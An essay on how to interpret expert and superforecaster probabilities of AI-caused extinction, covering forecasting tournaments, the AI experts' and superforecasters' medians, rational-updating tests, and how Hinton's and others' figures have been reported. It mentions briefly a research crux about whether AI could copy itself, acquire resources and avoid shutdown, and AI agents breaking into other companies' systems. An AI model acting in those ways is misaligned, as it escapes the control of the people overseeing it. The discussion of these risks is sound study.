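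The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 to 2015, had more encouraging results. Several thousand volunteers forecast world events, and each year the researchers called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, whereas most would have dropped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. An hour of training improved other volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%. Choosing the right people mattered more than the method of collecting their forecasts. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), elite forecasters clearly beat ordinary crowds three times as large, both when they traded in a prediction market and when they stated probabilities directly.

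Forecasting skill therefore exists, lasts from year to year and improves with training, at least on questions that close within about a year. It is much less clear whether that skill helps with a question about 2100.

### What 169 people thought in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts took part between June and October. They answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates, in four stages:

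1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second debate.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and arguments of the others, and its members could revise once more.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, and for persuasive written arguments. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

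Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

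The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that, if a catastrophe happened, superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at around 18% and experts at around 25%. These figures are rough, since the median person may differ between the two questions, but the groups seem fairly close on how bad a catastrophe would get.

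Neither group expected much danger soon. Even the AI experts gave extinction by 2030 a one in 5,000 chance, and their median for 2050 was about 1.1%. Hubinger now puts the risk by 2036 above 10%.

A policy recommendation can reverse depending on which group a reader believes. Clancy, an economist who works on science policy, used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. He calculated that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that of the superforecasters. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that speeding up science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than a century of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' figures to lead to the same conclusion, and Clancy leans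 towards the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks to pandemics and nuclear war. An AI researcher's p(doom) may therefore partly reflect how dangerous she finds the world in general, and a listener could check this by asking for her estimates of dangers she doesn't study.

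Months of discussion and prize money for persuasion barely changed either side's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the original hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would lead both to good predictions. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

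Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation, which is that forecasters may have looked for confirmation of what they already thought. Ideal reasoners who examined the same evidence would have moved closer together, but people who reason this way might not, especially when no answer will arrive in time to prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger starts only when AI becomes far more capable.

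### How the first 38 questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the participants performed. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that presumably treats each date as a separate question. Those 38 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

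Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, which chance could easily explain. College graduates who answered some of the same questions did far worse, at about the participants' 3rd percentile. So the tournament had selected good forecasters, but the superforecasters did not show their well-known advantage over experts.

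Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suit such rules. The rules' success on these questions is therefore a poor reason to use them to forecast extinction.

Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would lift a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. Combining people was therefore worth more than five times as much as choosing the best group. Even the medians showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and none of beating the trend. A median also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and on AI nearly everyone expected too little. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually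 happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

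Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the four results together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, this would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the factor is about 2.8. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress would then give about 74% of their trust to the experts and 26% to the superforecasters.

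Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both because they expected slower change. The same scepticism about new technology made them less accurate on AI, so the near-tie in overall accuracy may hide two habits of mind, each better suited to some technologies than others.

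### What the missing correlation can support

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. A listener therefore can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the person who said 0.1% and the person who said 10%.

A correlation near zero in a small sample doesn't rule out a real one. The margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction with 169 people, and would be about 0.19 with only the 110 or so who stayed to the end. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions. If lasting skill explains 30% of the variation in scores and luck explains the rest, luck would shrink any real correlation to about 55% of its size. The true correlation could then be as large as 0.27 given the full sample's margin of error, or 0.35 given the smaller sample's.

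Suppose that one standard deviation in people's estimates of extinction risk is a factor of ten. With a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, someone one standard deviation more skilled than average would typically give an estimate about twice as high or half as high. That difference would matter to anyone choosing between 1% and 2%, but it is much smaller than the eightfold gap between the groups. So if the most skilled forecasters had strongly favoured one side, the study would probably have detected it.

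That conclusion applies only to the kind of skill the questions measured, and only among people like the participants. Height hardly predicts who scores most in professional basketball because all the players are tall, and the tournament's participants were similarly close to one another in skill. Adding the less accurate college graduates to the comparison wouldn't help much, because the format of the question determined whether they appeared more worried about AI extinction than superforecasters or far less worried.

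The accuracy scores also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. A researcher who understood AI deeply could lose her advantage on questions about carbon capture. Karger and colleagues also found that the most worried participants' short-run forecasts looked much like everybody else's, so scoring those forecasts could hardly have separated the camps, even with more questions.

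One skill, predicting other participants' forecasts, did correlate with giving lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth at this skill, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. Hadshar says there is some evidence that people who are good at this also forecast better in the short run, but nobody knows if that extends to the long run. However, the top fifth included only five AI experts, and superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may already know each other's views.

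### Whether underestimating AI progress discredits a low estimate of risk

People worried about AI can use the table of AI results to make a good case against the superforecasters. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years apparently had a poor model of how fast AI improves. Low estimates of risk partly depended on that model. The arguments teams recorded for low estimates included that progress might require new breakthroughs and that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave transformative AI, which the institute defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, only a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070.

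Other records show that forecasters often, but not always, underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an earlier contest with cash prizes, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) but not on other indicators, such as computing power. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with results on five benchmarks. The medians were about right for AI research tasks and very hard mathematics, fairly close for operating a computer and fixing software, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some respondents had reasoned that Cybench sounded hard and had not extended the existing trend.

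AI also appears to have improved at forecasting faster than expected. In February 2026, the median superforecaster in a panel survey expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute presented those answers. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Although this falls short of beating them, even 2028 now looks late. In this case, at least, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did.

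The best defence of the superforecasters is that their estimates stayed below the experts' even when they assumed fast AI progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. On this assumption, the estimated chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. So if superforecasters fully corrected their timelines, their estimate would still be half the experts' original figure and a sixth of the experts' figure under the same assumption.

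Even this increase may be exaggerated. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, so part of the 1% may reflect other dangers. But the assumption was only that AGI would arrive by 2070. If it arrives in 2030, researchers will have much less time to learn how to control it, and a superforecaster might reasonably give a probability above 1%.

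Most of the superforecasters' remaining reasons concerned a powerful AI's abilities and goals. Their teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. These arguments don't depend on how soon a model wins a medal in mathematics, so a forecaster who was badly wrong about benchmarks could still be right that people in remote places would survive.

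The conditional answers still leave a reason for doubt. Many superforecasters seem to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which supports both a low probability of a gold medal in 2025 and a low probability of extinction. This assumption has worked well in geopolitics and on hydrogen. If it has repeatedly failed for AI, they should rely on it less for all AI questions, including how quickly a capable system could gain power and how well governments would respond.

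A listener should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate after these errors, perhaps by about the factor of four that their own answers imply. The errors don't justify adopting the experts' figure, because the experts assigned an average probability of only 24.6% to what happened, and nobody has tested their views on what a superintelligent system would do with its abilities.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

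Scott Alexander suspected that the tournament had failed to change minds because many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and had to discuss them alongside dozens of other questions. The institute's next project, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts. The worried participants had been suggested by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

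The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
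|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's probability of catastrophe fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by two hundredths of a point, but the moves were similar in relative terms. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

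Much of that movement had causes outside the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't explain their continued disagreement.

The project mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Participants proposed events, most of which would be settled by 2030, and estimated the risk of catastrophe with and without each one. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one member from each camp, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the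 gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities were weaker cruxes. This fits the tournament's finding that accuracy on such questions is not a guide to whose long-run view to trust.

Forecasters who expect to change their probability only slightly can still change it a lot if an unlikely event happens. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who would rise to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Sceptics said they would respond much more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that changed one group's forecasts would often not change the other's.

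The two sides agreed about when AI would become capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2100 therefore excludes most of the period that sceptics find dangerous, which helps explain why the groups gave such similar forecasts when the institute asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years.

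The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the slow pace of most change, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

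Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of that last difference. One suggested that the worried camp has to rely on theory to explain why the future would break with the past, because every precedent favours the sceptics. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people selected for good judgement. He added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history. This is a fair reason to discount their confidence, but the superforecasters' arguments didn't persuade the experts either, so a failure to persuade can't count against only one side.

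More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he hasn't. Either way, Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much being right about AI in 2030 should raise our trust in a group's forecasts for 2100. A sceptic could be wrong about when AGI arrives and still be right that it would take centuries to displace us.

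## How experts' numbers change over time, and what a change tells a listener

The participants in the 2022 tournament barely changed their estimates, but some well-known experts, including Hinton and Christiano, have publicly revised their views. A revision can seem more informative than the number, because something presumably prompted it. Probability theory limits how a sensible person's probabilities can change over time, so a listener can check for some kinds of mistake long before anyone knows how AI turns out.

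### Why nobody can plan to become more worried

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% but is certain that next year's AI models will raise her estimate to 20%. She should say 20% today, because she already has her reason for the higher estimate. If she is unsure what her estimate will be next year, her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

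In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people breaking this rule, himself included. He writes that many people became much more worried each time a lab released a better model, although they could have predicted better models. He also points out that someone at 1% can't coherently think it more than 50% likely that she will later be at 2%, or more than 10% likely that she will later be at 10%. If she thought it 60% likely that she would reach 2%, her expected future figure would be at least 1.2%, even if it fell to zero in every other case.

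The rule requires only that an expert's current probability equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person with a p(doom) of 42% thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If that would raise her figure to 50%, the alternative must lower it to 10%, since 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She can think an increase is four times as likely as a decrease, as long as the decrease would be four times as large. So a run of small increases doesn't prove that an expert is irrational.

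One of Carlsmith's readers described the opposite case. If the chance of doom is 1% every year until 2050 and zero after that, a person's probability should fall a little with each safe year, from about 21% at the end of 2026 to under 10% at the end of 2040. An expert who says "20% by 2050" on both dates has therefore become much more worried.

Repeated reversals are harder to justify. Another reader considered an expert who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. She can give each rise a probability of at most 2/3, because otherwise the average of her possible later estimates would be above her current 20%. By the same reasoning, she can give each fall at most 7/8. She should therefore have given all ten round trips a combined chance of no more than half a percent.

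### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test that works even if the tester has no idea what evidence the forecaster saw. They follow two quantities as a forecaster's probability p changes:

- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

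For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single step from p to p′. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster knows p and expects p′ to equal it on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole path. Uncertainty is zero once everybody knows the answer, so the total movement she should expect equals her starting p(1 − p).

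We can check this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

Suppose an expert says 10%, then 50%, then 15%. Her movement is 0.4² + 0.35², or about 0.28, while her starting uncertainty was 0.09. She has already moved about three times as much as she should have expected to move in total, and she is slightly less certain than when she began.

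A coherent forecaster can still exceed 0.09, because it is an average and she may meet misleading evidence. Starting from 10%, she has up to a 20% chance of reaching 50% at some point, and from there up to a 59% chance of falling back to 15%, so her chance of doing both is at most about 12%. Among 25 coherent experts who all started at 10%, as many as three could follow such a path, and journalists would probably write about those three. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single path from 10% would need a movement above 1.64 before their general test could reject coherence at the usual 5% level.

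The paths of many experts are more informative than the path of one. If 20 independent experts all started at 10%, their movement would average 0.28 or more by luck less than about one time in a hundred, even with the largest variance the theory allows. But AI experts aren't independent. If all 20 became alarmed by the same model and calmed down in the same month, their paths would be closer to one path than to 20 as evidence.

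Careless answers also add to the total, because squared changes don't cancel. An expert whose belief never changes, but who alternates between telling interviewers 10% and 20%, adds 0.01 with each switch and reaches her allowance of 0.09 after nine. The test can't show that a single expert is too stubborn, because a coherent forecaster can easily go years with almost no movement.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated and still change her probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe one who forgets everything except the latest piece of news. She interprets that news correctly each time, so over many questions her probabilities match how often the events happen, but they keep swinging without her ever becoming more certain.

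The two economists applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of 291 events, made by 3,408 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify, and about 64% of the volunteers revised their forecasts too much. The habit was fairly stable among people who forecast a lot, with a correlation of 0.71 between excess movement in the first half of a year and in the second. Prices on a large sports-betting market had much less excess movement, at 4.6%, or 1.2% without the smallest bets.

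### How accurate forecasters revise

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether the way people revise their forecasts shows how accurate they are. They studied 515 volunteers from the same project, on 481 questions. To keep the comparison fair, they measured each person's revision habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

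| Changes of mind | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

(These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice as large as the formula (p − y)² would give.)

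Small revisions and frequent revisions helped for different reasons. People who made small revisions had mostly started close to the truth, so they had little to correct. People who revised often started no closer than anyone else, but they improved while the question was open and also read more of the news. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

Forecasters can lose accuracy by changing their numbers too little. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller, and accuracy got worse by as much as 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better on their last forecasts with bigger changes.

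This seems to contradict Augenblick and Rabin, who found too much movement in much the same group of people. Atanasov and colleagues also found too much movement when they used a similar measure, and only the volunteers who took small steps moved by the right amount. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer one way to reconcile the results in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster like that would change their probability too much after minor news and too little after decisive news. Most news about AI risk is weak evidence, so I expect overreaction to be more common, except after decisive news.

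Atanasov and colleagues suggest using people's habits of revision to spot good forecasters when outcomes are a long way off, and they give disruptive technologies as an example. The idea is attractive for AI, but small steps were a good sign in their study because most of the people who took them had started near the right answer. On extinction, nobody can tell a person who started near the right answer from one who is merely stubborn. They also measure steps in percentage points, so a researcher's move from 0.1% to 1% would count as tiny even though she now thinks extinction is ten times as likely. The median question in their study was open for only 81 days, and they warn that their results may not hold where news comes in large jumps, as it does in drug trials.

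As well as changing their minds, experts often become more confident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined whether growing confidence is justified, using three years of forecasts by 2,860 volunteers. In the first month, people were on average 59.0% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% sure and right 76.1% of the time. The questions had changed in the meantime, so the researchers also tracked confidence and accuracy within each question. Both rose as the closing date approached, and confidence was always slightly higher than accuracy.

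So these volunteers' growing confidence was justified, but they had clear questions, regular scores and a deadline that came closer every day. Someone estimating the risk of extinction doesn't have clear questions or regular scores, and may not have a deadline. Moore and colleagues mention that the experts in Tetlock's older study, who had no such feedback, were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points on long-term questions in their own fields. Even in the tournament, people who said they were absolutely certain were right only 84% of the time, less often than those who said 95%. People's ratings of their own expertise on a question also had little to do with their accuracy.

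### Hinton's number since 2023

Hinton has stated a probability often enough for a listener to follow it over several years. The Chinese news site DoNews collected his figures in October 2026 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"). The article gives his words in Chinese translation, so the English versions in the table are approximate, except for the September interview, which The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes in English.

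| Date and occasion | Outcome | Time span | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, after leaving Google | catastrophic consequences for humanity | none reported | about 10% |
| 2024, the radio programme *Today* | an AI apocalypse | none reported | his view had hardly changed: 10% to 20% |
| 9 September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
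| October 2026, *The Guardian* | human extinction | the next few decades | 10% to 20% |

DoNews describes Hinton's 2024 answer as an increase, but Hinton first said that his view had basically not changed. When Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was in the studio, remarked that Hinton was going up, Hinton replied that if his view had changed at all, it was upwards. The two estimates may also be for different outcomes, catastrophe in 2023 and extinction in 2024. Catastrophe is more likely than extinction, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply a less than 10% chance of extinction, and a later estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction would be a bigger rise than it appears. But he may just as well have been using the words loosely both times.

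In September, Hinton was responding to someone else's number, Hubinger's "more than 10%", which the interviewer had asked him about. He found 10% reasonable, adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He might have said the same of 15%, but he called it silly to say 1%, according to the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿*, 2026).

In the same interview, Hinton described a much clearer revision to his timeline. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't apply to these estimates, because it relies on probabilities staying between 0 and 1, and a number of years has no such limits. But the estimates clearly got shorter, and he was comparing his own views on a single question.

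### The same belief over a different period

A listener can compare figures for different periods by converting them to a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over n years corresponds to 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) a year. If Hinton's 10% to 20% in 2024 meant about 15% over 30 years, the near end of his old window, it implied a risk of about 0.5% a year. His 10% over ten years implies about 1% a year. On that reading, the yearly risk roughly doubled even though his headline number fell by a third.

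The September and October figures are harder to reconcile. At 1% a year, the risk over 30 years would be 27%, well above the 10% to 20% he gave *The Guardian*. If the total over 30 years is 15% and the first decade accounts for 10%, the risk over the next two decades is only about 5.6% if humanity survives the first. Someone could believe this if he expects superintelligence within ten years and thinks that if it kills us, it will do so soon after it arrives.

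Judging by the whole record, I think Hinton's estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be has probably stayed at 10% to 20% since 2024, while his estimate of when it will arrive has changed a lot. A listener who has followed AI's progress has already seen much of the evidence for the change in timing, and Hinton has reported little that would change anyone's mind about the danger. He may also be giving interviewers a familiar figure without calculating it.

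Christiano's record is shorter but in some ways better. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. The word "now" implies that he used to think the risk was lower, but a listener can't tell whether his estimate doubled or rose tenfold. His next revision will be easier to measure because his latest figures have deadlines. If the first year passes safely and he learns nothing else, his 15% for the period up to September 2029 should fall to about 11.5%. If he still gives 15% for that period in September 2027, he will have become more worried.

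### How retelling creates revisions that never happened

Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and he gave no date. A year later, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) linked to Axios's report of his remark but listed his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Both the outcome and the time span had changed, even though the paper came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has done a lot to define such questions carefully. If Amodei next says that extinction has a 10% chance, someone will report that he has more than halved his p(doom), but he might not have changed his mind at all, because his original 25% wasn't specifically about extinction.

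Small changes like this are common. The headline on Chivers's article says Christiano reaffirmed a warning of human extinction, but his statement was about loss of control. DoNews's article says that in 2023 Hinton spoke of catastrophic consequences, but its summary line changes this to the destruction of humanity. The News International wrote that Hinton had told the BBC the risk was over 10%, but quoted him a few lines later as saying 10%. Phoenix attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, who had given no number.

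Most of these errors make the claim more dramatic, as one would expect if writers shorten a statement and keep its most alarming part. A listener who builds a series from news reports will therefore tend to see experts becoming more worried, whether or not they are. To avoid this, the listener can find the original words for both dates and compare the outcome and the deadline before comparing the numbers.

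### Whether Hinton is forecasting at all

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks Hinton's figure deserves no attention. According to DoNews, Huang said in September that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, all of which he called wrong. He said that the number rested on neither science nor research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist gave it. Huang puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at zero.

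Hinton answered in *The Guardian* that he wanted to convey a real chance of something extremely serious happening, not to make a prediction. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He had already conceded that everyone goes by intuition on this question, but he observed that people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests.

Huang is right that no research produced the figure, as Hinton admits. But Huang's own figure of zero has no better basis, and it is a much stronger claim. A coherent person who gives something zero probability can never revise upwards, whatever she sees, because her current probability must equal the average of those she might later hold, and none of them can be below zero. Failed forecasts are evidence about a forecaster, so Huang's complaint about Hinton's past predictions would be more useful if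 he listed them, but DoNews quotes only the general accusation.

If Hinton chooses a number to show that the risk is serious, though, a change in the number may show only that he wants people to take it more seriously. His car comparison doesn't support 10% over 1%, because few people would get into a car with a 1% chance of rolling over either. Yet he calls 1% silly as an estimate for AI, so he evidently does mean something by 10%, perhaps "far more than one in a hundred, and less than even". A listener learns almost nothing from a move from 10% to 15% within such a loose band.

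In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention, to build a reputation, and sometimes to help with decisions. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford also retells the story of an astrologer who had foreseen a death at the court of Louis XI. When the king, who meant to have him killed, asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king.

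In Harford's best example, planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully projected the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, which was what their company needed to know. Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI or preventing it from killing people.

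An official can't tell from a bare figure such as "fifteen per cent" whether to guard laboratories, slow down training or pay for research. But officials also have to decide how much to spend and how soon, and for that they need some idea of the size and timing of the risk. Hinton's shortened timeline would matter to anyone planning a ten-year research programme, even if his percentage never changed again.

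### What makes a revision worth hearing

When an expert revises her probability coherently, listeners can infer how strong she thinks the new evidence is. If she goes from 10% to 20%, her odds change from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. She therefore thinks the evidence is 2.25 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. A listener who starts at 1% and trusts her reading of the evidence should multiply his own odds by the same factor, which takes him to 2.2%, far below her 20%. If he had already taken the same evidence into account, he shouldn't change his odds.

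Experts could make this easier by saying in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's new dashboard, on which AI models forecast catastrophes, does something similar. In September the models forecast a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. They also forecast that this figure would be about 1.42 times as high if progress in AI's abilities by March 2027 reached the 75th percentile of their predictions. Anyone can check in March 2027 whether the forecasts changed as predicted.

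Hinton and Christiano have published nothing so detailed about their own changes. The best example comes from Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains a rise from 3.38% a year earlier. He starts from a list of claims that would each make doom less likely, gives every claim a probability, and combines them into what he calls his inside view. Three of those probabilities changed during the year. Recalculating his total after each change, in order, gives:

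| Claim | Old probability | New probability | Inside view after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 37.5% |
| Human-level AI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | 42.0% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 46.9% |
| People could identify and stop a dangerous AI | 20% | 30% | 42.2% |

This is much more useful than a total. Robins became more worried for two reasons and less worried for a third, which offset most of one of the other two. AI agents that broke into other companies' systems made him doubt that clever machines will be good. The same incidents got the attention of governments and AI companies, which made him more hopeful that people will react in time. A reader who thinks governments will soon lose interest can reject that change and keep the rest.

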